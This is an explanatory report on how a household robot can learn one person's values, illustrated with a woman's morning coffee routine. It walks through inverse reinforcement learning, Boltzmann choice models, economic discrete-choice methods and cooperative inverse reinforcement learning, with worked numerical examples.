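# How a robot can learn what an object is worth to one particular person

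## What a robot has to learn when it learns one person's values

Preference learning is the area of robotics and artificial intelligence concerned with inferring what a person wants from what they choose, how they carry out a task, when they correct a machine and what they tell it. In a home, most of this evidence is everyday behaviour. Ana, the example throughout, makes coffee at seven each morning. She grinds the beans, brews a pot, fills a chipped blue mug and sits down at the kitchen table, where her housemate is usually eating breakfast. A household robot watches her do this for a month and then has to help.

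Robots that can do the physical work are being developed. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot that fills and tamps the coffee filter, locks it into the machine, places a cup, starts the brew and hands over the espresso. Start-ups have begun testing humanoid robots for home use, though the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wide adoption to take years. But a robot could make perfect espresso without having learned why Ana drinks it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of 312 test tasks for robots that handle objects, separately scores whether the robot finishes the task and whether it does so in the way the person prefers.

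Ana could have at least five reasons for drinking coffee in the morning. She may like the taste, need the caffeine, enjoy the routine, be attached to that one mug, or want company at the table and use the coffee as an excuse to sit down.

People's explanations of their own habits give some support to most of these readings. For *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?*, Ágoston, Urbán and colleagues (2017) interviewed 26 regular consumers, turned their reasons into a questionnaire and gave it to 598 Hungarian students and working adults. They found six motives in the answers: alertness, habit, mood, social reasons, taste, and the management of symptoms such as headaches. The motives tended to occur together. For example, people who scored high on habit tended to score high on taste (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ana therefore probably drinks coffee for several reasons at once,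 and the robot needs to learn their proportions. None of the 39 reasons that the researchers tested mentions a particular mug, so the study provides no evidence for or against that reading. The six motives also may not be universal. A Turkish version of the questionnaire reproduced them well, but in *Testing a beverage-context explanation for caffeinated beverage consumption motives in Japan*, Kato, Oshima and Watanabe (2026) found that the six-motive model fitted the answers of 1,207 Japanese consumers poorly.

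On an ordinary morning the robot can ignore Ana's reasons, because whatever they are, she wants beans in the grinder and a clean blue mug at seven. Her reasons matter when something is missing, because what the robot should do then depends on them.

| What Ana mainly values | The coffee has run out, but there are decaffeinated beans and black tea | The blue mug is in the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
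| The taste | Brew the decaf | Use any clean mug |
| The caffeine | Make black tea, and plenty of it | Use any clean mug |
| The routine | Set out the decaf beans and let her grind and brew them herself | Put another mug in the usual place, on time |
| The blue mug | Pour any hot drink into that mug | Wash the mug by hand before seven |
| Company at the table | Make two cups of whatever the housemate is having | Set out two clean mugs |

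The case of the empty coffee tin distinguishes all five readings. The dishwasher case mainly shows whether the mug matters to Ana, and it can't distinguish taste from caffeine. She would need "plenty of it" if she drank tea for the caffeine, because Ágoston and colleagues put a cup of ground coffee at about 100 milligrams of caffeine and a somewhat larger cup of black tea at about 50, so it takes two cups of tea to replace one of coffee. If Ana wanted caffeine that morning, a robot that brewed her a good pot of decaf would have done the task well without helping her.

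In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same observation about a cash machine. Someone walks up, presses some buttons and takes the money. Nearly always they are making a withdrawal, and an onlooker feels they can see this. Yet the person could be stealing with a secret key sequence, or acting in a film. If they step back and do it all again, the onlooker starts to wonder, and a camera operator nearby shows that the person is acting. The surrounding evidence changes the onlooker's interpretation even though the movements at the machine stay the same.

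### Whose value, and what carries it

The phrase "the robot knows what coffee is worth" is ambiguous in two ways. The value the robot has learned could be Ana's, most people's, or its own. That value could also belong to coffee as a kind of thing, some feature of it, an individual object, or a place in a routine.

Here, "value" means how desirable something is to someone, not a moral principle. Russell, quoted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, applies the word to "anything from pizza to paradise". Ana's values, for example, include how much she likes or dislikes dark roast.

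A robot has to learn what an object is worth to the person it serves, which may differ from its worth to the robot or to most people. The robot's own value is the easiest to rule out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that learns Ana wants coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Most people's value is harder to rule out because it is so often a good guess. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. According to Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, current systems settle such details with generic priors, which are assumptions about people at large made before seeing any evidence about the user. Russell instead wants a separate predictive model for each person, billions of them in principle, each with its uncertainty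 made explicit.

Children also seem to have to learn that another person's tastes can differ from their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, let 159 toddlers taste crackers and raw broccoli. An experimenter then tasted both, acting delighted by one and disgusted by the other. For about half the children, she acted delighted by the broccoli. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. The 14-month-olds gave her whichever food they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave her the food she had enjoyed, even when they disliked it. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) caution that the older toddlers' success proved fragile in later studies.

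The researchers chose crackers for the experiment because they expected nearly every child to prefer them, so a toddler who hands over a cracker has offered both their own favourite and the popular favourite. A robot has no tastes of its own, so its version of the mistake is to bring Ana what people generally like.

One way to find out what Ana values about a thing is to ask what could replace it without loss to her. If she values coffee as a kind, any coffee will do. If she values a feature such as caffeine, anything with enough of it will do, coffee or not. If she values the individual mug, an identical one from the same shop won't do. If she values the routine, the same cup that matters to her at seven in the morning may mean nothing to her at four in the afternoon.

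*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scene much like the one in Ana's kitchen, in which a robot serves coffee in the wrong mug because it doesn't know which mug belongs to the user or which one they usually drink coffee from. The paper calls such facts and preferences about individual objects "personalized object knowledge" and contrasts them with general object properties. This knowledge covers who owns an object, what the owner uses it for and where it belongs; the research the paper draws on adds the object's place in daily routines and its emotional value. A robot can't learn most of this from how a mug looks. In *COOL* (2026), a robot in an office where some objects look alike works out who owns each one by accumulating observations of people handling them. Because two indistinguishable mugs can have different owners, the robot has to keep track of each mug individually.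 Even then, knowing who owns a mug doesn't tell the robot how attached the owner is to it, since Ana may own six mugs and care about only one.

Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Ana's taste for very dark roast may be unusual, but it depends on a feature that any bag of dark beans has. Most people would object to having their wedding ring swapped for a perfect copy, so a robot could learn from common opinion alone that an individual ring matters. The entry "Ana likes coffee" in a robot's memory identifies the person, but not what to buy when the shop is out of her usual brand.

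### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person's behaviour from which a robot learns, such as a video of one of Ana's mornings. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Ana's policy might be to grind the beans at seven and pour the coffee into the blue mug when the pot is full. The robot could copy this policy and do well until the coffee tin is empty, but videos of thirty ordinary mornings would not show it what Ana does then.

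A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number for how much the person values it. With Ana's reward function, the robot could compare tea and decaf on a morning unlike any it had seen. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who for this reason call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A wrong reward function transfers just as easily, and the robot will then pursue the wrong thing in every new situation.

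Reward functions usually depend on *features*, which are measured properties of an object or a situation. In one of the test scenes that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The features that matter are the cup's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it stays. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, a form that Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume:

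R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is a situation, each φ is the measured amount of one feature in it, and each w is a weight for how much the person cares about that feature and whether they want more or less of it. In this model, learning Ana's reward function means learning her weights.

To illustrate the weights with invented numbers, suppose each drink has a score from 0 to 1 for caffeine and another for how close it tastes to Ana's usual coffee. Coffee scores 1 for caffeine and 1 for taste, decaf 0 and 0.9, and black tea 0.5 and 0.2. The drinks rank coffee, tea, decaf if all of Ana's weight is on caffeine, and coffee, decaf, tea if it is all on taste. Coffee comes first either way, so Ana would behave the same under both weightings as long as there is coffee in the tin.

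*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Treating Ana's behaviour as optimal requires the large assumption that what she does in the mornings is a good way of getting what she values.

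Even then, a single demonstration has many possible explanations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a person who moves a cup to keep it away from a laptop. The robot could instead conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths.

*Preference inference* is the wider task of estimating what a person wants from any available evidence, including demonstrations, corrections, choices between options the robot offers, and plain speech. Speech can take the person by far the least effort. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that telling a robot you would like coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making yourself coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

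The rest of this report depends on two terms. *General worth* is how good an object is for people on average, or by common opinion. *Person-specific value* is how much one particular person values it, and why. The caffeine questionnaire illustrates the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who got most of their caffeine from coffee scored taste at 3.68 on average and habit at 3.19. These averages give some indication of coffee's general worth and where it comes from. But the standard deviations, which measure how far individuals typically lie from the average, were 1.16 and 1.27. That is large for a five-point scale, and someone who knew only the averages would often be off by a full point about an individual. The gap is even wider for the mug, which a charity shop would probably turn away but which may be the one thing in the kitchen that Ana would be upset to lose.

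### Five views and three disagreements

There are five main views on how a robot should get from general worth to person-specific value.

- Infer it from choices: the robot watches what Ana does and works back to the reward function that best explains it.
- Be taught: the robot treats Ana as a partner who knows what she wants and can act so as to show it, which is the position of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.
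- Start from what people share: the robot begins with a general picture of human preferences and revises it as it gets to know her, as Russell proposes in the 80,000 Hours interview.
- Ask: the robot puts a question to Ana when it lacks something useful and remembers the answer, as in the system that Hu and colleagues built.
- Attend to the particular object: the robot keeps track of the blue mug as that very mug, because a list of its qualities may leave out what Ana values in it.

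A real robot could combine several of these views, which differ on three questions. The first is how much Ana's behaviour would leave uncertain about her values even if she never made a mistake and the robot could watch her forever. The second is what happens when the robot is wrong about how she chooses, for instance because she reaches for the coffee half asleep and the robot takes it for a considered decision. The third is whether the robot can represent what she cares about at all if its designers gave it features for caffeine, warmth and taste but none for the mug.

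## Inferring a person's reward from their choices

After watching Ana for a month, the robot has thirty recordings, each hundreds of movements long. Researchers who want robots to infer values from choices would replace those recordings with a few weights that explain them, because the weights are a much shorter description than the movements and carry over to new situations.

Abbeel and Ng tested the claim about shortness in a simulated world of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. A square's reward depended only on its region, and most regions had none. A simulated expert moved to collect as much reward as possible. One learner copied the expert's move in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. Another inferred the rewards and planned its own moves, and it came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copier needed.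 It had to estimate at most 64 numbers, whereas the copier had to learn a move for each of 16,384 squares. But Abbeel and Ng built this world so that the reward was simpler than the behaviour. Ana's morning behaviour could be simpler than her reward, since "grind, brew, pour, sit down" is a short rule and the mixture of motives behind it may not be short.

The argument from new situations is stronger, and economists have relied on it for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review of the two fields, describes a Danish example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate has hardly changed, records of past purchases can't show directly what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred what Danes value in cars from how they bought and traded them under the high tax, then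 simulated what the same people would do under other rates. In their simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of these results depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. Similarly, a robot's record of a person's past choices can't show directly what that person would want done with the empty coffee tin in a new situation.

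### Four methods, from 2000 to 2008

The idea of inferring a purpose from behaviour is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Lecture slides from McGill (2024) trace it to work by Kalman in 1964. The modern methods all describe the person's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In Ana's kitchen, "beans ground, pot empty" could be a state and "start the brew" an action. The learner knows, or can estimate, everything except the rewards.

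In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell began with the strictest case, in which the learner knows what the person does in every state and all of it is optimal. Let V be the total discounted reward that Ana can expect from each state onward if she carries on as usual. Her usual action is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to states with a higher V. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from Bellman's equation, which splits the value of a state into its own reward and the discounted value of what comes next. The state's own reward is the same whatever Ana does there, so it cancels out of the comparison. And because the rewards determine V, the condition becomes a set of inequalities about the rewards alone:

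(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ is the table of probabilities for moving between states when Ana does what she usually does, Pₐ is the corresponding table for an alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. V equals (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Each pairing of a state with an alternative action adds one inequality. If Ana makes coffee when she could have made tea, the robot can discard every reward function under which tea would have led to something better.

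Many reward functions pass this test. One gives zero to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. The learner therefore needs another rule for choosing among them, and IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have used different rules for different applications. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that maximises the total margin by which the person's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty for the size of the rewards. The margin is there because, as The Gradient explains, a useful reward function should clearly separate desired from undesired behaviour. The penalty favours simple reward functions in which most states have no reward.

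This rule can assign Ana a motive without any evidence about it. Suppose coffee is worth 2 to her either way, while tea is worth 0 if she drinks for the taste and 1 if she drinks for the caffeine. When tea is the only alternative, coffee's margin over tea is 2 if her motive is taste and 1 if it is caffeine. If the size penalty is small, the rule picks taste because the margin is larger, no matter how many mornings she chooses coffee.

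Abbeel and Ng found in 2004 that a robot can sometimes do without the right reward function. They added up how much of each feature a policy produces over time, again counting later amounts for less:

μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s) is the list of feature measurements in state s, and E is the average over everything that might happen. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. So if the robot's behaviour produces the same feature totals as Ana's, it is worth as much to her, whatever her weights are. If the totals differ slightly, the loss to her is small. The algorithm looks for such a match as follows.

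1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights on which the person's totals beat those of every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its totals and go back to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. A designer can pick one, or the program can choose among them at random in proportions that reproduce the person's totals.

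Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them bad, at a fixed speed faster than all the other traffic. The features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and then a person looked at the results and picked a policy.

| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, human driver | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
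|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two rows show most clearly why it is useful to infer values from behaviour. Both drivers spent 6% of the time in collision, so counting crashes would not tell them apart, but one collided on purpose and the other through indifference. The learned weight on collisions is clearly positive for the driver who sought them and close to zero for the driver who simply stayed in lane.

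However, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only how well the policy performs in the world where the person gave the demonstrations, and they state that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. A robot could match Ana's totals for caffeine, flavour and time at the table on every ordinary morning and still have the wrong weights when the coffee runs out.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single answer. They gave every possible reward function a probability and revised the probabilities as evidence came in. For this they needed a formula for how likely a person is to take an action if a given reward function is theirs, and they used

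P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number α expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best. This is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, which takes its name from a formula in physics for how probable a system's energy states are. Under this rule a bad choice is unlikely but possible, so one odd morning doesn't eliminate a reward function as it would under Ng and Russell's inequalities.

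The other ingredient is a prior, the probability of each reward function before the robot has seen any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when nothing is known about the rewards in advance, and one concentrated near zero for worlds where most states don't matter. For a task with a goal, they propose a prior under which a few states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Ng and Russell's earlier method is a special case of this framework. If the person's behaviour is optimal and fully known, their method gives the most probable reward function under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. Its size penalty therefore amounts to assuming that most things are worth nothing to the person.

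There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the change would alter the best policy, the program repairs the old policy in a few steps, which takes less computation than planning again. It then accepts or rejects the change at random, with odds that depend on how well the new reward function fits the behaviour and the prior. Over a long run, it visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. In randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better policies. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect programs rather than people. One had stopped learning slightly too early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

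Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential formula to whole paths instead of single steps. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists how much of each feature the path contains and θ holds the weights. They derived this formula from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities that reproduce the person's average feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng required, while assuming nothing else about what the person prefers. To fit the weights, the program compares the features in the observed paths with those the current weights predict. It raises the weight of any feature that people choose more often than predicted, lowers the weight of any chosen less often, and stops when the two agree. If each action has only one possible outcome, the program can't get stuck on a second-best solution.

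The two exponential models can disagree. Suppose Ana has two coffee recipes that both begin at the grinder and one tea recipe that begins at the kettle, and all three are worth the same to her. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each recipe a probability of one third, so she makes coffee two mornings in three. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the grinder and the kettle a probability of one half each. Ziebart and colleagues object to this because equally good paths should be equally likely, and because the best path in such a model isn't always the most probable one. Their own result for Ana also looks odd, since learning a second way to make coffee shouldn't by itself make her want coffee more often.

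They tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who carried GPS trackers for 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles in about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the remainder, and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route, including miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

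A simple model that always predicted the fastest route got 72.4% of the distance right, and it predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on 43.1% of trips. Ziebart and colleagues' model improved these figures to 78.8% and 53.0%, and the other IRL methods fell in between. The assumption that drivers want to arrive quickly therefore accounted for most of what the best model could predict.

The 25 drivers also shared one set of weights. Ziebart and colleagues call the result the drivers' "collective utility function", which is closer to general worth than to person-specific value. They write that route advice would be easy to personalise by observing a single user, but they did not test this.

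Their model also handles chance only approximately, by assuming that random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this assumption by letting each choice depend only on what the person has seen so far. Ana's choice at seven, for example, can't depend on a power cut at five past. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular form of IRL at the time.

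### The same formula in economics

Economists had been using the Boltzmann rule for decades under the name multinomial logit. In a *discrete choice model*, a person picks one option from a list. In McFadden's 1973 version, the appeal of each option has a part that the researcher can model and a part that only the chooser knows. Rawat and Rust describe how Rust extended this in 1987 to sequences of choices with lasting consequences. The person always takes the option with the greatest total appeal, but the choices look partly random to a researcher who can't see the private part. If the private parts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann rule. Machine learning researchers call the same formula softmax.

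Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the match extends to whole sequences of choices. In the economists' model, private shocks of a standard size move the person from one option to another, while the IRL model replaces these shocks with a small bonus for keeping choices varied. With suitable scaling, the two models predict the same probability for every choice, so no one could tell which is right from a record of what Ana did in each situation, however long the record.

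The difference still matters for a robot meant to help. Suppose Ana has tea instead of coffee about one morning in eight. An economist would say she had a reason the robot couldn't see, perhaps a sore throat. Tea was then the right drink, and the robot should try to find out what was different that day. On the IRL account, Ana varies her choice for the sake of variety, so the robot has nothing to find out. Rawat and Rust side with the economists here, remarking that it isn't clear why people would care how varied their own choices are.

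According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly use inferred rewards to predict how people would act under new conditions and whether they would be better off, while IRL researchers mainly use them to train machines from expert demonstrations. A machine that only has to reproduce good driving can use a wrong reward function, as long as it produces the right driving. Whenever something runs out, a household robot also has to make the kind of predictions economists want, because conditions have changed.

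### Taste or caffeine

The Boltzmann rule allows the robot to calculate how much each of Ana's choices reveals about her motive. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, which the robot considers equally likely to begin with. If Ana drinks for the taste, coffee and decaf are each worth 2 to her and tea is worth 0. If she drinks for the caffeine, coffee is worth 2, tea 1 and decaf 0. Water is worth 0 on both. With α = 1, the probability that she takes coffee when the choice is coffee or tea is

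e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 on the taste hypothesis, and
e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 on the caffeine hypothesis.

Dividing 0.88 by 0.73 gives 1.2, so one such morning multiplies the odds of taste over caffeine by 1.2. For several mornings, the robot multiplies their ratios together.

| What Ana does | Probability if taste | Probability if caffeine | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses coffee over water | 0.88 | 0.88 | Even |
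| Chooses coffee over tea, once | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.2 to 1 for taste |
| Chooses coffee over tea, five mornings running | 0.53 | 0.21 | 2.5 to 1 for taste |
| Chooses decaf over tea, once | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.3 to 1 for taste |
| Chooses tea over decaf, once | 0.12 | 0.73 | 6.1 to 1 for caffeine |
| Chooses coffee when coffee, decaf and tea are all there | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.4 to 1 for caffeine |

The robot could watch Ana choose coffee over water for years and learn that she values coffee, but not whether she wants the caffeine or the taste, because both motives predict that choice equally well. To find out, it needs to see her choose between drinks when her choice would depend on her motive, as with decaf and tea. Seeing her choose decaf over tea once is stronger evidence about her motive than seeing her choose coffee over tea five times.

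The bottom row shows that the available alternatives affect even which motive a choice supports. If tea is the only alternative, making coffee is slight evidence that Ana wants the taste. If there is also decaf in the cupboard, making regular coffee is evidence that she wants the caffeine, because someone who drank coffee only for the taste would be as happy with decaf and would often choose it. A recording of Ana making coffee is therefore incomplete evidence unless the robot also knows what else was in the cupboard and whether she considered it.

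The calculation also depends heavily on α. A full month of choosing coffee over tea would give odds of about 270 to 1 for taste, but both hypotheses rank coffee above tea, so all of this evidence comes from slips that Ana didn't make. Under the Boltzmann rule, if she drank for the caffeine, she would have had tea on about one morning in four, and she never did. If she chooses more reliably, with α = 3, someone who drank for the caffeine would take tea on only one morning in twenty, and the month's evidence shrinks to 4 to 1. The odds from a single choice of decaf over tea, which were 3.3 to 1, rise to 21 to 1. So when Ana acts more consistently on what she values, the robot learns less from her routine and more from an informative menu. Its confidence after an ordinary month therefore rests largely on an assumption about how often she slips, and people don't slip in the tidy way that the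 rule describes.

The robot may have to act before it is sure. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner with several candidate reward functions does best, on average, by weighting each one by its probability and acting on the weighted average. When the tin is empty and the robot considers both motives equally likely, decaf is worth an average of 1 to Ana and tea 0.5, because the right drink is worth 2 to a taste drinker and only 1 to a caffeine drinker. The robot should therefore brew decaf, and switch to tea only once caffeine is more than twice as likely as taste. But at even odds, brewing decaf will give Ana a drink worth nothing to her half the time.

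Two hypotheses are also too few. People tend to drink coffee for more than one reason, so a more realistic robot would consider every mixture of taste and caffeine. If the two mattered equally to Ana, decaf would be worth 1 and tea 0.5, and she would choose decaf over tea with a probability of 0.62. The robot couldn't distinguish this mixture from pure taste after one morning, so it would need several informative mornings, preferably with different menus.

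### Inverse reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to infer a route preference function with 360 million parameters, which captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved their quality by 16 to 24%. This work does what the Pittsburgh project did on a much larger scale, and it has the same limitation for serving one person because it pools the trips of many travellers.

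Kang lists other current uses. Labour economists infer what workers want from the job offers they accept, and health economists infer how doctors weigh risks against benefits from the treatments they choose. Marketing analysts use purchases and redeemed coupons to predict how customers will respond to a new offer, a problem close to that of the empty coffee tin. Engineers infer rewards from expert pilots and drivers, then use those rewards to train machines.

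Much of the recent technical work aims to reduce the computation this inference requires. The classic methods test each candidate reward function by computing how a person with that reward would behave. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids repeating this calculation and runs up to a thousand times faster, even when a neural network represents the person's preferences.

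Newer methods aren't always more accurate. *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation for the software package econirl, compares methods from both fields on a simulated grid of 64 squares. It measures how far each method's estimated choice probabilities are from the true ones. Rust's method from the 1980s was off by 0.0004 and took 12 seconds. Maximum causal entropy IRL was off by 0.36 after more than four minutes and failed to converge in any of its three runs. A recent neural method called GLADIUS was off by 0.22. Results from one small grid don't establish which method is best in general, and Rust's method needs far more computation in worlds with many states. But a kitchen described by a few drinks and a few features has few states, so the older methods may be good enough there.

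Ana's robot has little evidence about her preferences, since it has only thirty mornings to learn from and most of them offer the same choices. It could wait for the shop to run out of her usual beans, or put decaf and tea on the counter one morning and see which she takes.

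## Treating the person as a teacher

Ana could run that experiment for the robot. She knows why she drinks coffee, and if she wants the robot to know too, she can put the coffee away one morning, set out decaf and tea, and choose the tea while the robot watches. The methods described so far don't allow for this, because they assume that she makes her coffee exactly as she would if nobody were learning from her.

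Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have two objections to plain IRL, and they illustrate both with coffee. One is that the robot could end up trying to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise Ana's reward. Her behaviour then changes only the robot's estimate of what her reward depends on.

The other objection, which is harder to meet, is that IRL assumes a person does a task efficiently, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. On an efficient morning Ana never opens the cupboard with the spare beans, because the tin is full, and she never leaves the pot on the hot plate too long. A good lesson would cover both situations. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a pot itself, "even if the first results are undrinkable".

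### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which describes the person and the robot as two players in a game with the same payoff. A CIRL game extends the Markov decision process to two players:

- in each state s, the human takes an action a_H and the robot an action a_R,
- a single reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) counts for both players,
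- only the human knows the parameter θ, which determines the reward, and
- both players know the starting probabilities for s and θ.

In Ana's kitchen, θ could be her weights on caffeine and taste. The robot can do more for Ana if it has a better idea of θ. Because they share the reward, she has reason to put some effort into teaching and the robot into learning, even though the definition doesn't require either.

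Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve. The robot has to consider what Ana wants, Ana has to consider what the robot thinks she wants, the robot has to consider that, and so on. For cooperative games in general, the computation needed to find a solution can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes.

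This helps because a coordinator who doesn't know θ could make the decisions for both Ana and the robot. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives Ana a rule such as "if you drink for the caffeine, make tea; if you drink for the taste, make decaf". Ana follows the rule, and the coordinator updates the probabilities for θ after seeing what she does. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker and faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP in this way, and that the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

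The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. Once it has updated those probabilities, it no longer needs the recordings of Ana's mornings. But POMDPs are hard to solve. The coordinator is also fictional, and while an engineer can program the robot to follow an agreed plan, Ana may not follow her part of it.

### Paperclips and staples

An example from the same paper shows why an expert's ordinary behaviour can be the wrong way to teach a robot. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

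Suppose the person acts like an expert working alone, so that she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its best response is to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples.

This works badly for someone with no strong preference. If she is exactly indifferent, every item is worth 0.5 to her, so any two items are as good as any other two. If she happens to make two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45 to her, when it could have made 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that their expert makes one of each when exactly indifferent, but the problem returns if she has even a slight preference. With θ = 0.49, her options are as follows.

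| The person makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. A person who takes the robot into account makes one staple and one paperclip, which lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.10. In general, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore the best signal when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

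The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best lessons, but the average gain here is tiny. Only about one person in nine has a θ in that range, so the total, averaged over all values of θ, rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Ana can face a larger trade-off. Suppose, using the invented values from the previous section, that she drinks coffee for the caffeine, and that the robot starts at even odds between caffeine and taste and learns from a single morning. If she makes coffee when she could have made tea, the odds move the wrong way, to 1.2 to 1 for taste. When the coffee runs out, the robot will brew decaf, which is worth nothing to her. If she makes tea instead, she loses 1 that morning, but the odds move to 2.3 to 1 for caffeine, and the robot will make tea when the coffee runs out, which is worth 1 to her. She comes out ahead if the coffee runs out more than once. Because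 a teacher can choose the alternatives as well as the action, she could teach the robot more by hiding the coffee and choosing tea over decaf. She would still lose 1, but the odds would move to 6.1 to 1 for caffeine.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the benefit in a less artificial task by simulating a robot moving around a grid. A simulated person steered it for the first half of the time, and it moved by itself for the second half. The reward at each point depended on how close that point was to each of 3 or 10 centres. The robot knew where the centres were, but only the person knew their weights, which were between −1 and 1. The robot estimated the weights with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

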